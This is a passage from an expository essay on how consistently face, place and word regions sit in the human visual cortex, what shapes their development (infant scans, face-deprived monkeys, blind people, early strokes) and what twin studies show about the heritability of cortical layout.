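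Chen and colleagues have better evidence for two separate face regions than the count itself. The posterior region has thinner cortex than the middle one and more myelin, the fatty insulation around axons. This alone is not very persuasive, because both properties change gradually along the gyrus, so any patch towards the back would differ from any patch towards the front. The gap between the regions is stronger evidence, because in separate scans of the same people it responded more to bodies than to faces. A gradual change from back to front would not produce a region for faces, then one for bodies, then another for faces. Most people probably have this arrangement, but its borders and the number of smaller clumps around it probably vary.

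A fixed reader depends more on whether a given spot prefers faces in most people than on the number of clusters. The group that emphasised variation also found the most agreement on this measure. With surface alignment, its best spot, in the right middle fusiform gyrus, was face-selective in 22 of the 25 participants (88 per cent), compared with Zhen's 64 per cent. Several things could explain the difference. Surface alignment may have matched the brains better, and the scanning method was more sensitive. The group also counted any face-selective voxel, whereas Zhen and colleagues counted only voxels inside one labelled region. With only 25 people, chance is also more likely to inflate the highest value among thousands of voxels.

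Axons follow molecules rather than coordinates, so even a perfect map in millimetres would not settle what genes can reach. If a face region lay in the same type of tissue in everyone, an axon that recognised the tissue could find the region wherever it was. The tissue's position does differ between people. *Cytoarchitectonical analysis and probabilistic mapping of two extrastriate areas* describes two areas of the posterior fusiform gyrus, identified in postmortem brains by the arrangement of their cells. Hardly any point belonged to the same area in nine or ten of the brains.

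Some researchers think that the posterior and middle face regions lie in different tissue areas, FG2 and FG4. The group that scanned 25 people tested this and found that the border between the two areas separated face clusters no better than arbitrary lines did. But they had to use an average border from other people's brains, because nobody can yet see the real one in a living person, and an average border could easily miss a true match between tissue and function. The maps may therefore understate how reliably a molecular cue could lead to a face region, but there is no good estimate of how much.

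### Places, words and language

How much a region's location varies between people depends on the region. The parahippocampal place area, which responds to buildings, rooms and landscapes, is one of the more predictable. In *Defining the most probable location of the parahippocampal place area*, Weiner, Barnett and colleagues (2017) used surface alignment to build a probability map from 12 people, then tested how well it predicted the region's location in 12 others. This is a stricter test than measuring overlap within one group, because a map fits the people it was built from somewhat better than it fits other people. Rosenke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the region lies close to the junction of two grooves. Their own map, made from different people on a different scanner, corresponded closely to Weiner's.

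Rosenke's team found the place area in all 19 of their participants, and its position was about as consistent as that of the early visual areas. Researchers used to think that an area's position was less predictable the further along the visual pathway it lay, but Rosenke's team attributes part of that impression to cruder measurements and alignment. The place area may also have two parts, like the fusiform face area. *Preferential signal pathways during the perception and imagery of familiar scenes* reports a consistent division into a front and a back part in a sample of 44 people.

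The visual word form area, which responds to written words, is much less predictable. Rosenke and colleagues looked for it using numbers and made-up words, and found it in 17 of the 19 participants. Sixteen had it on the left and five on the right, so four must have had it on both sides and one only on the right. Regions for written characters overlapped less between people than those for any other category, and aligning the folds did not increase the overlap.

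Size is part of the reason, because two small regions 5 mm apart may not overlap at all, while two large ones the same distance apart may share most of their area. Across all the regions in the study, size and overlap were strongly correlated (r = 0.83 on the left and 0.85 on the right). The word region also lies along a groove that is often broken into pieces, so surface alignment has fewer consistent landmarks to match. Whatever the cause, a fixed reader would still miss a small region whose position varies between people.

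Language in general depends on a network in the frontal and temporal lobes, which researchers usually locate by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. Its regions vary in position between people, as visual regions do. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, but a minority process it mainly in the right, which is more common among left-handers.

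A reader connected only to the left hemisphere would be on the wrong side for that minority, even if its connections there were spread more widely. Connecting it to matching zones in both hemispheres would solve this problem, but in most people half of its inputs would then come from the side that contributes less to language. That would weaken the signal relative to everything else the inputs carry.

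### One spot or the whole zone

Suppose genes could direct a fixed reader either to the single best spot for faces or to the whole zone in which the face region may lie. With a single spot on the right, Zhen's figures imply that the reader would contact the posterior fusiform region in 64 per cent of people. In the other 36 per cent, it would receive a weaker face signal or, worse, a signal about something else. If the reader also contacted the best spot on the left, and the two sides varied independently, at least one contact would be inside a face region in about 80 per cent of people. The gain would be smaller if people with a displaced right region tend to have a displaced left region too.

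Contacting the whole zone would reach the face region in almost everyone who has one, but it would also reach neighbouring regions. To measure this overlap, Rosenke and colleagues drew each zone from all but one of their participants, then checked which category each voxel in it responded to most in the person left out. In the face zones, 52 to 72 per cent of voxels responded most to faces, 10 to 43 per cent to bodies, and 2 to 25 per cent to written characters. In the place zones, 77 to 82 per cent responded most to places. In the character zones, only 41 to 52 per cent responded most to characters, and up to 38 per cent to bodies. This test used volume alignment, so better alignment might give zones that include less of the neighbouring regions.

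A simple model shows what the mixing does to a reader. Assume that every voxel gives a response of 1 to its preferred category and 0.4 to any other, and that the reader takes the average over all the voxels it contacts. If a share f of the voxels prefer faces and a share b prefer bodies, the reader's responses are

to a face: f + 0.4(1 − f)

to a body: b + 0.4(1 − b)

and the difference between them is 0.6(f − b). The table below is an illustration. The shares are round numbers chosen to fit within Rosenke's ranges, and the value of 0.4 is an assumption.

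| What the reader contacts | Voxels that prefer the target | Voxels that prefer bodies | Response to the target | Response to a body | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spot inside the right region | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Whole place zone | 80% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Whole face zone | 60% | 25% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Whole character zone | 46% | 35% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

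A reader of the whole face zone still responds more to faces than to bodies, but the difference is about a third of what a well-placed single spot would give. For written characters, the difference almost disappears. A single-spot reader works poorly only in people whose spot is in the wrong place. A whole-zone reader works moderately well in nearly everyone, but its strong response to a body could be mistaken for a weak response to a face. Which is better depends on the instinct. A false alarm about a face may do little harm, in which case a broad, unreliable reader could still be worth having.

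Genes need not choose between these extremes. A molecular gradient could make connections dense in the middle of the zone and sparse towards its edges, where the region is less likely to be. Inhibition could help more. Let f(v) be the probability that spot v prefers faces and b(v) the probability that it prefers bodies. For a reader with connection strength w(v) at each spot, the expected difference between its responses to a face and to a body is

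0.6 × the sum over all spots of w(v) × [f(v) − b(v)]

The reader therefore works best with excitatory connections where faces are more likely than bodies and inhibitory connections where bodies are more likely. Category regions have preferred positions, so genes could use position to set these connections. If the cells were exchangeable, the bracketed terms would all be zero.

Rosenke's body zones on the side of the brain are unusually pure, with 80 to 94 per cent of voxels preferring bodies. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 85 per cent of a zone's voxels prefer bodies and 10 per cent prefer faces. Its average response would be 0.91 to a body and 0.46 to a face. A circuit that added the face zone's activity and subtracted the body zone's would score 0.76 − 0.46 = 0.30 for a face and 0.55 − 0.91 = −0.36 for a body. It could distinguish faces from bodies in most people, even though its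 inputs from the face zone are thoroughly mixed. The subtraction would need inhibitory neurons in between, because the axons that leave the cortex are mostly excitatory, but innate circuits have many inhibitory neurons.

The model's task is easier than reading concepts in one respect, because participants in these studies were looking at pictures or films. A reader of concepts would also have to respond when someone only thinks of a face.

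## Why these regions form roughly where they do

The word region forms in a fairly predictable place, even though evolution has had little opportunity to produce genes for reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read. Something that evolved for other reasons must therefore guide the word region to its place. The same thing might guide the face region, so finding the face region in much the same place in nearly everyone doesn't show that genes reserve that place for faces.

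One candidate explanation is the map of the visual field. The early visual cortex contains a map of the retina, as the superior colliculus does, and higher visual areas roughly preserve it. Eccentricity, an object's distance from the point where the eyes are looking, matters most here. People look directly at faces and words, whereas a room or a landscape extends to the edges of vision. If each category takes over the cortex it stimulates most during childhood, faces and words will end up in cortex for central vision, and scenes in cortex for peripheral vision. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* lists curvature and fineness of detail as other features that could steer a category towards cortex that already favours them.

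Long-range connections could also determine where a region forms. A patch that handles written words needs input from the eyes and a connection to the language regions. If only one patch has both, it will become the word region in anyone who learns to read. The tissue might matter too, since patches of cortex differ in their cells and layers, and some may suit a task better than others.

Finally, genes might make certain neurons prefer faces before a baby has seen any. This is the only explanation in which genes carry information about the category itself. In the others, genes provide only general-purpose wiring, and the brain learns the categories from experience. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

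### The word region before reading

The word region's preference for words comes from learning. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes a study in which the region responded more to Hebrew words in people who read Hebrew than in people who did not. To find out what determines the region's location, US researchers scanned children at age five and again at eight, after they had learned to read.

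At age eight, 29 of the 31 children had both a word region and a face region in the left hemisphere. The group then checked how the same tissue had responded at age five in 14 children who couldn't yet read. The future word region had responded no more to letters than to faces or made-up letters, but the face region had already responded most strongly to faces. The scans could have detected a stronger response to letters, because they did so in eight other children who could already read at five.

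The future word region did not yet respond to letters, but its connections were already distinctive. Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water along bundles of axons to estimate which parts of the brain connect to which. The researchers had usable diffusion scans from 11 of the children at five. They trained a computer model on ten of the children to predict a voxel's response to words at eight from its connections at five, then used it to predict the eleventh child's response map from that child's connections alone. The predicted and real maps had an average correlation of 0.47 (after a standard transformation), compared with 0.26 for a prediction from the other children's average map. The scans were too noisy for any method to achieve a perfect score. Predicting half of a child's data from the other half gave a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the model with the same amount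 of data.

Connections therefore predicted some of the differences between children as well as the word region's shared location. A fixed reader might find the region even where it is displaced, if the reader's axons followed the same cues as the axons that link the region to the rest of the brain. However, nobody has identified those cues, and 11 children is a small sample. By the age of five, the children had also heard years of speech, which may have shaped the connections.

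Newborns have much less experience. In *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) used scans of resting babies less than a week old to measure which parts of the brain became more and less active together. The place where adults have the word region was more closely coupled to the language regions than its neighbours were, even though those neighbours also favour central vision, so eccentricity alone would not explain the difference. But coupled activity does not prove that two regions are directly connected, because a third region could be driving both.

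Other newborn scans suggest that much of the visual cortex has a layout at birth. *Development of visual cortex in human neonates* examined 73 babies within a day of birth. Activity in an area correlated more strongly with its counterpart in the opposite hemisphere (0.29 on average) than with adjacent areas (0.19) or distant ones (0.04). Without internal divisions in the cortex, an area would be unlikely to match its counterpart in the other hemisphere better than its neighbour.

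Evolution connected a patch of visual cortex to language long before anyone could read. *The reading brain*, a recent review, suggests that the connection served purposes older than reading. These include linking mouth shapes to sounds in lip reading, some gestures to the sounds they accompany, and the appearance of objects and people to their names. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

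The connections also keep changing after birth. Among five- and six-year-olds, *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* found stronger coupling with the word region in children who had begun to read than in those who had not. It did not find the link to the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area, reported in older children. The newborn's wiring is probably a rough bias that learning to read then strengthens.

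That bias may differ between families. *Patterns of Neural Functional Connectivity in Infants at Familial Risk* compared 98 infants with and without a family history of dyslexia and found different patterns of functional connectivity in the left fusiform gyrus, where the word region later forms. The difference appeared long before the infants could read, which suggests a genetic influence but doesn't prove it, since families also share environments.

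### Pokémon and the map of the visual field

The map of the visual field is also present very early. Newborn monkeys can't hold their gaze steady long enough for researchers to measure this map directly, so researchers inferred it by comparing activity in higher visual areas with activity in the primary visual cortex, where the layout is well known. According to *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, the inferred maps differed by an average of 2.2 degrees of visual angle from maps measured directly in the same two monkeys after they were 18 months old.

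Testing whether this map determines where a new category region forms required images that many children had looked at intensively in the same way and that evolution could not have prepared them for. *Extensive childhood experience with Pokémon suggests eccentricity drives organization of visual cortex* (Gomez, Barnett and Grill-Spector, 2019) used Pokémon, the characters from a 1990s video game. Children played the game on a tiny screen, so the characters occupied only the centre of their vision. If eccentricity determines the location, responses to Pokémon should lie in cortex for central vision. Other theories predict other locations, because Pokémon also differ from faces and places in how animate they are and how many straight edges they have.

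Gomez and colleagues scanned 11 adults who had played Pokémon heavily as children. Stanford Magazine's *The Power of Pokémon* (2019) reports that a small fold in the visual cortex responded more to the characters in these adults than in a control group. The responses were in similar places across players, and the team concluded that childhood eccentricity, or how far from the center of gaze the characters had appeared, predicted their location. No gene can have specified that location for Pokémon. But the sample was small and, according to Stanford Magazine, included Gomez and Barnett. A study of one category in one location also can't show that eccentricity matters more than all other factors.

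Eccentricity can't be the only influence on where these regions form. Researchers trained young monkeys on three sets of shapes that all appeared in the same part of the visual field. The monkeys developed a separate patch for each set, in an arrangement that was consistent between animals. If eccentricity alone determined location, the three sets should have shared the same cortex, so the shapes themselves must have had an influence.

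The map may also be more complicated than a smooth change from central to peripheral vision. In *An Eccentricity Gradient Reversal across High-Level Visual Cortex*, Daniel-Hertz, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied 27 people and found that a region that responds to limbs, beside the face regions, favours peripheral vision. Researchers had assumed that this part of the cortex favoured central vision. People often see their own limbs at the edge of vision, so experience could have produced the exception. If experience can change the map locally, genes have less control over what the cells at a given position will respond to.

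Eccentricity also makes it hard to test the tissue explanation separately. *Metabolic organization of macaque visual cortex reflects visual field topography* measured an enzyme that marks cells with high energy use and found that its concentration follows the eccentricity map. Differences in the tissue may help to create category regions, or years of looking at things may create the differences in the tissue. Measuring this enzyme in the higher visual cortex at birth would help to distinguish these possibilities, but nobody has done so yet.

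### Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces

If genes gave some neurons a preference for faces, the preference might develop even in an animal that had never seen a face. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them. The three had toys, cloth surrogates and daily play, and they saw plenty of hands. Four control monkeys grew up with other macaques.

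By 200 days of age, the control monkeys had face patches in the usual places along the superior temporal sulcus. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent patches or none. To check whether any preference for faces was real, the researchers excluded voxels that responded to objects and compared the remaining pattern across scanning sessions. The patterns correlated at 0.72 in the control monkeys but only 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, so the deprived monkeys' apparent face preferences did not stay in the same place between sessions.

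The damage was specific to face patches. The deprived monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the normal places, and their hand patches were somewhat larger than those of the controls (311 voxels on average against 202). Their eccentricity maps were also normal, even in the part of the cortex where face patches usually form. That region still received its usual input from central vision, but it had not become selective for faces.

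Arcaro and colleagues propose that young monkeys learn to look at faces because faces are rewarding, and that this looking stimulates the cortex for central vision until face patches form there. The monkeys' gaze fits the proposal. In 19 pictures showing both faces and hands, every control monkey looked more at the faces and every deprived monkey looked more at the hands. The control monkeys also began to favour faces before their face patches appeared.

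The deprived monkeys could have been born with a face region and lost it through disuse, since early deprivation does harm other parts of the visual system. Babies born with dense cataracts, for example, have permanently reduced acuity even after the cataracts are removed. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found face patches at birth, or a genetic marker for them. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans of four normally reared infants, two of them from the age of 10 days, in which the patches emerged gradually. An innate region that is undetectable at birth and absent without experience would be hard to distinguish from a learned one.

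This answer is convincing about the patches, but less so about an early interest in faces. *Face processing in animal models* cites experiments in which Japanese macaques preferred faces after months without seeing any, and in which rhesus macaques raised without faces showed a crude preference at three weeks. Arcaro and colleagues dispute the result in Japanese macaques because the deprived animals' preference was not statistically significant. But they showed their own deprived monkeys no pictures of faces before 90 days, so they could have missed a preference that fades without use. An innate tendency to look at faces would help explain why face patches form so reliably, even if the cortex itself had no innate preference for faces.

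According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, even after the deprived monkeys began to see faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys. A fixed circuit that reads from the usual place would still receive an abnormal signal years later.

### Human babies

Scans of human babies give more support to an innate preference, although the first ones did not. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reports that in six babies, no region responded more to faces or scenes than to objects. But babies wriggle and soon lose interest, so these scans may have missed a real preference.

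For *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022) built a more sensitive scanner coil for babies' heads. They recruited 87 babies, obtained usable data from 52 aged 2 to 9 months, and based their main test on 19 babies scanned with the new coil. For each region, they used part of a baby's data to choose voxels from the zone where adults have that region. They chose the 5 per cent with the strongest response to the region's category (faces, scenes or bodies) relative to objects. They then measured those voxels' responses in the rest of the data, so that noise in the selection could not create a false preference.

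The fusiform face area responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes. The parahippocampal place area responded most to scenes, and a region on the side of the brain responded most to bodies. These preferences did not appear when the team analysed data from an older coil in the same way, so the older coil probably explains the earlier failure. But even with the new coil, four other regions that are selective in adults, including the occipital face area, showed no significant selectivity for their category.

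Simple visual features don't easily explain the face result. Both the object videos and the swirling patterns shown between videos contained more curves and coarse detail than the face videos, yet the face area responded more to faces. This is evidence against curvature as the main cause, but it is less informative about eccentricity. The place area is more puzzling, because it responded about as strongly to the swirling patterns as to scenes.

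Even the youngest of these babies had been looking at faces for two months, so their preference may not be innate, but if they learned it, they learned it quickly. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* finds adult-like scene responses before babies can move around independently. Babies may not need to explore rooms to develop a place area, but they could still have learned from the many rooms they saw while being carried.

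Researchers also disagree about the age at which face responses begin. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, scalp electrodes detected a face response in babies older than 4 months but not in the 17 aged 3 to 4 months. Scalp electrodes pick up activity from a wide area, so they could miss a small patch that a scanner detects. However, *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* found that the medial prefrontal cortex, far from the visual areas, also responded more to faces than to other things, with no detectable change with age. If so, faces engage a network that extends well beyond vision from early on, and connections to that network could help determine where the face area forms.

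### Face regions in people who have never seen

Seeing faces does not seem to be the only thing that determines where the face region forms, because category responses in the visual cortex are laid out very similarly in people born blind and in sighted people. In *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck (2017) scanned 14 people blind from birth while they heard sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects. They also scanned 20 sighted people, who both heard sounds and saw pictures. Sounds produced a stronger category preference in the visual cortex of blind people than in that of sighted people, though a weaker one than pictures produced in sighted people.

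These are group-level results, and critics pointed out that the study did not show a face region in any individual blind person, so it could not establish exactly where such a region lies. A later experiment, in which people born blind explored 3D-printed faces by touch, reported face-selective responses in the fusiform gyrus of individual participants. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained adults blind from birth to recognise faces using a device that turns images into sound. After training, the fusiform gyrus responded more to the trained faces than to other categories heard through the same device.

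People can therefore develop a face preference in roughly the usual place without sight. This makes pre-existing connections or an innate category preference the likelier explanations, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. A patch connected to regions that handle voices and social information would be well suited to processing faces, whether someone saw, heard or touched them.

Blind people and the monkeys were deprived in very different ways, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Blind people know what faces are and learn about them through touch and conversation, while the monkeys had never encountered an uncovered face. The monkeys' visual cortex was also processing hands and objects, which may have competed for the same tissue. Some experience of faces, through any sense, may be necessary for the region to form, with connections then determining where. Species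 differences could also matter, but it would be unethical to test this by raising children without seeing faces.

### Language after early brain damage

Strokes around the time of birth provide a more drastic test, because they can destroy the tissue where language normally develops. In adults, a large stroke in the left hemisphere often causes a lasting loss of language. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* describes people who had such a stroke as babies. Years later, they performed well on tests of word structure, sentence comprehension and complex grammar. When they listened to sentences, the active regions in the right hemisphere mirrored the usual language regions in the left.

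*The cerebellum specializes for language* describes an even more extreme case, a 14-year-old girl born without a left hemisphere. Her language depended completely on the right side of the cortex, and she had no cognitive or linguistic impairment.

The right hemisphere may be able to take over language after an early left-sided injury because it already takes part in language early in life. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing*, note that children use the right side more than adults do, and that the usual preference for the left is weaker at first. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* reports a finding consistent with this explanation. Among four-year-olds who had had a left-sided stroke, those whose language pathways had shifted further to the right had better language skills.

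Such recoveries are not guaranteed. *Against cortical reorganisation* emphasises that most babies who have a stroke develop lifelong disabilities of movement, thought or behaviour. The healthy hemisphere can't take over just any function, and language may recover only because that hemisphere already has nearly the same wiring.

This weakens Sutskever's objection to hard-coded cortical coordinates, which was based on cases of children who had lost half their brain. If language moves to the mirror-image position, the coordinates still work as long as they include both sides.

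### What the genes have to specify

The "innate" and "learned" readings of this evidence are closer than those labels suggest. If genes give a patch of cortex input from central vision, a bias towards curves and connections to regions that handle social information, that patch will come to respond mainly to faces in any ordinary childhood. Someone could reasonably call it an innate face region, even though the genes need not specify what a face looks like. The same patch might respond to something else if the child never saw faces. The word region must have developed in roughly this way. The cortex may also have an innate preference for faces themselves, especially given the results from babies, but the face region's predictable location is not enough to show this.

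A fixed reader connected to the right patch works whether or not genes describe faces. If faces had reliably ended up in that patch for millions of years, natural selection could have favoured such a connection. Written words also have a fairly predictable place today, but there has been too little time for a connection that exploits it to evolve.

The reader would fail in people with unusual childhoods or wiring. Someone who never learns to read has no word region for it to sample, and a monkey that has never seen a face has no normal face signal in the usual place. In someone whose language has moved to the right hemisphere, a connection in the left hemisphere reaches the wrong tissue. In people born blind, the signal may be in the correct place but weaker, so a threshold that suits sighted people might be too high. Unusual experience could also cause false alarms if a new category, such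 as Pokémon, took over cortex that the reader samples.

The categories in these studies are all broad, and people encounter each in a characteristic way. It is much harder to see what would give "rival" or "my own death" a predictable place in the cortex. Neither usually appears at a particular position on the retina, so only connections could determine its location, and these would have to differ from those of every other abstract idea.

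## What twin studies show about genes and the layout of the cortex

Identical twins share a genome, so if genes fixed the exact position of the face region, both twins would have it in the same place, and any measured difference would be scanning error. Researchers usually compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who also share a womb and a home but only about half of the genes that vary between people. This comparison gives an estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences.

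### The twin method

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg (monozygotic, or MZ) and fraternal twins from two (dizygotic, or DZ). The method splits the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. The genetic share is h². The share from the environment that makes twins alike, such as their home, is c². Everything else goes into e², which covers experiences that only one twin had, accidents of development and measurement error. Identical twins have all of their genes and their shared environment in common, while fraternal twins have half of the genetic share and all of the shared environment. The correlations between twins should therefore be

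rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

Solving these equations gives

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

For example, correlations of 0.60 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins give h² = 0.50, c² = 0.10 and e² = 0.40.

*Genetic influence on functional brain activation to an affective face matching task* (2026) compared brain responses to emotional faces with responses to shapes. In one area of the right fusiform gyrus, the correlation between twins was 0.45 for 60 identical pairs and 0.22 for 68 fraternal pairs. The formulas give 0.46 for genes, −0.01 for the shared environment and 0.55 for the rest. A share can't be negative, so researchers usually fit a statistical model instead, which here gave 0.45, 0 and 0.55. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the genetic share was 0.25 to 0.64.

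These formulas assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, h² will wrongly include the resulting similarity. The formulas also assume that the effects of genes add up. If particular combinations of genes matter, fraternal twins will be less than half as alike as identical twins, and h² will come out too high. If parents resemble each other genetically for the trait, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes, and h² will come out too low. Genes can also act through experience. A child whose genes make faces interesting will look at more faces, and h² will include the effect of that extra looking.

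### Faces, places and words

In *Nature versus Nurture in Ventral Visual Cortex*, Polk, Park and colleagues (2007) made the first well-known comparison of how twins' brains respond to different categories. They measured how similar the pattern of activity across the ventral visual cortex was within each of 24 pairs of twins. Identical twins had more similar patterns than fraternal twins for faces and places, but not for made-up words or chairs. In the University of Michigan's *Twins study shows genetic basis for face and place recognition*, Polk suggested that evolution might have shaped the response to faces and places, because they matter to many species, but not the response to writing. He also argued that similar brain anatomy could not fully explain the result, since it should have made identical twins' responses to words and chairs more alike too.

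*Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Visual Word Form and Fusiform Face Areas* (2014), a French study by Pinel, Lalanne and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scanned 16 identical and 13 fraternal pairs of right-handed men. They searched within 12 mm of each region's usual position and averaged the most active voxels there, rather than comparing whole patterns, so their measure captured how strongly a region responded regardless of its exact location. For the left word region, the correlation was 0.82 in identical twins and 0.41 in fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.80. For the face region, identical twins did not resemble each other significantly in either hemisphere.

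Both results are less certain than they look. When Pinel and colleagues fitted the full model to the word region, they estimated the genetic share at only 23 per cent (interval 0 to 85) and the share from the shared environment at 52 per cent (interval 0 to 84). The model fit the data almost as well with either one left out. The twins' word regions clearly responded with similar strength, but shared schooling could explain that as well as shared genes could.

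The face data are even noisier. The correlations between fraternal twins were negative (−0.45 on the left and −0.29 on the right), so the formula would give heritabilities of 1.45 and 1.02, which are impossible because heritability cannot exceed 1. Pinel and colleagues warn that they may have lacked the power to detect a genetic effect. The 2026 study of emotional faces, which had more than four times as many pairs, found one in the right fusiform gyrus.

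The studies also measured different things. When Pinel's team repeated Polk's analysis on their own twins, they got much the same result. Identical twins had more similar patterns for faces (p = 0.003), with only a trend for words (p = 0.074). But the identical twins' grey matter was also more similar, especially around the face regions and much less so around the word region. Words also activated a smaller part of the area that Polk had analysed, so inactive voxels may have hidden a similarity. The difference Polk found between faces and words may therefore be partly anatomical. In Pinel's examples, twins' face regions lie in similar positions but differ in size, whereas their word regions are more similar in size than in position. For a fixed reader, a similar position would help with the place condition, and a similar strength would make it easier to set a threshold.

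Differences between identical twins can also reveal the effects of experience, because genes can't explain them. In *Investigating Unique Environmental Contributions to the Neural Representation of Written Words*, Park, Park and Polk (2012) found that identical twins differed more in their brain responses to words and made-up words than in their responses to strings of consonants or invented letters. Scanner noise should affect all four about equally, so the extra difference probably comes from the twins' different reading experience.

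### Category regions and the folds of the cortex

In *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas* (2020), Abbasi, Duncan and Rajimehr compared responses to faces, bodies, places and tools in a much larger sample, 134 identical and 78 fraternal twin pairs from the Human Connectome Project. They selected the voxels with the strongest preference for each category in the average brain and estimated how heritable that preference was in each voxel. Where the genetic effect was significant, it explained about 25 per cent of the differences between people. Among face regions, only the fusiform and occipital face areas showed a strong effect.

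The typical voxel must be less heritable than that, because the average leaves out every voxel that failed the test. The model also had no separate term for the shared environment, so its heritability estimates would have included any such influence. Abbasi and colleagues tested the same voxels in everyone, so a voxel could seem heritable either because genes affect how selectively a region responds to faces or because they affect where that region lies.

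The heritable voxels in face regions clustered on the crests of the folds, where the cortex was also thicker, while those in place regions clustered at the bottoms of the grooves, where it was thinner. This may be because connections between related areas form before birth and pull on the cortex as it grows, so genes for wiring affect both the folds and the regions. Alternatively, the scanner may pick up a cleaner signal in some parts of a fold than in others, and noise lowers measured heritability.

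Anatomy doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Voxels where the response was heritable hardly overlapped with those where folding, thickness or myelin was heritable. Identical twins had more similarly shaped brains, but this was equally true of the category-selective cortex that showed no genetic effect on responses. Chen and colleagues studied the two fusiform face regions in 121 identical and 75 fraternal pairs. They also found that identical twins had more similar patterns of face preference, but not of thickness or myelin. Their twins came from the same project, so this support is only partly independent.

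### From whole lobes to single points

Heritability is highest for gross anatomy. *Morphometric Analysis of Neocortical and Infratentorial Structures* (2025) reports a heritability of 0.88 for both the occipital and parietal lobes, and cites a study of 236 older twins that found 0.67 for total occipital lobe volume.

Maps of the visual field are far less heritable. Alvarez, Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *Heritable functional architecture in human visual cortex*, measured them in the first three visual areas of twins. Heritability was about 20 per cent for polar angle, the direction of a point from the centre of gaze, and 8 to 12 per cent for eccentricity, its distance from that centre. It was 11 to 19 per cent for the size of the patch of the visual field that each spot of cortex responds to.

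To study finer patterns, researchers need a method that can handle thousands of numbers per person. One such method takes a table of how similar each pair of people's brain responses are and estimates how much of that similarity follows their genetic relatedness, which is set at 1 for identical twins, 0.5 for other siblings and 0 for unrelated people. Anderson and colleagues used this method in *Heritability of individualized cortical network topography* (2021). *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* (Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) cites their study, among others, as evidence that genes influence the individual layout of cortical networks at rest.

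Gruskin and colleagues applied the method to 178 adults, including 51 identical and 34 fraternal pairs, who watched film clips in a powerful scanner. The rise and fall of activity was 59 per cent more similar between identical twins than between strangers, and 24 per cent more similar than between fraternal twins. Yet heritability was only 0.06 to 0.07 when they averaged activity over each of 400 patches of cortex, and it averaged about 0.02 for single points on the cortical surface.

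| What researchers compared between twins | Source | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy of the occipital lobe | *Morphometric Analysis of Neocortical and Infratentorial Structures* | 0.88 |
| Response of one fusiform area to emotional faces | *Genetic influence on functional brain activation to an affective face matching task* | 0.45 |
| Category preference of single voxels, significant ones only | Abbasi and colleagues | about 0.25 |
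| Visual field maps | Alvarez and colleagues | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Response to films, averaged over a patch | Gruskin and colleagues | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Response to films, single points | Gruskin and colleagues | about 0.02 |

In the table, heritability falls steeply from large structures to small ones, but the rows come from different methods and samples, so only the last two are directly comparable. Connectivity doesn't fit neatly into this sequence. *The heritability of multi-modal connectivity in human brain activity* found that genes accounted for 17 per cent of the differences between people in the average connection, and *Heritability of the human connectome* found less than 5 per cent at the level of single regions. But when Gruskin and colleagues compared the whole set of connection strengths within or between networks, heritability was higher, at about 36 per cent.

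### How much of the fall is noise

Measurement error counts towards e², so a noisy measure always looks less heritable than it is. If a measure's reliability is the share of the differences between people that is real rather than error, then

measured heritability = true heritability × reliability

For example, a trait with a true heritability of 0.50 would have a measured heritability of 0.45 if the reliability were 0.90, but only 0.10 if it were 0.20. Anatomical scans are very reliable, but measurements of the activity of one point in the cortex at one moment in a film are not, and Gruskin's participants saw only one of the clips more than once. Gruskin and colleagues attribute the sixfold gap between connectivity and activity partly to this difference in reliability, because each connection strength summarises a whole scan. Averaging over a patch of cortex also cancels out some noise,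 which probably explains much of the difference between the last two rows of the table.

Small samples add a different kind of error, which can raise or lower an estimate. Gruskin's team measured the neural timescale, which is how long activity tends to persist in a person's cortex. Its estimated heritability in the same people was 0.38 on one day and 0.75 on another.

Some of the fall in heritability at finer scales does seem to be real. The best evidence comes from a study of 1,115 children aged nine and ten, including 170 identical and 219 fraternal twin pairs. *Dissociation of reliability, predictability and heritability*, by Busch and colleagues, used hyperalignment, which rotates each person's patterns into a common space, to compare coarse connectivity between large regions with fine connectivity between small points. Individual differences in the fine connections were more reliable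 than those in the coarse ones, but less heritable. Noise would have made them less reliable. An earlier paper by Haxby and colleagues, *Hyperalignment* (2020), also found that fine-scale differences between people became more repeatable after this alignment, so they are not just scanner error.

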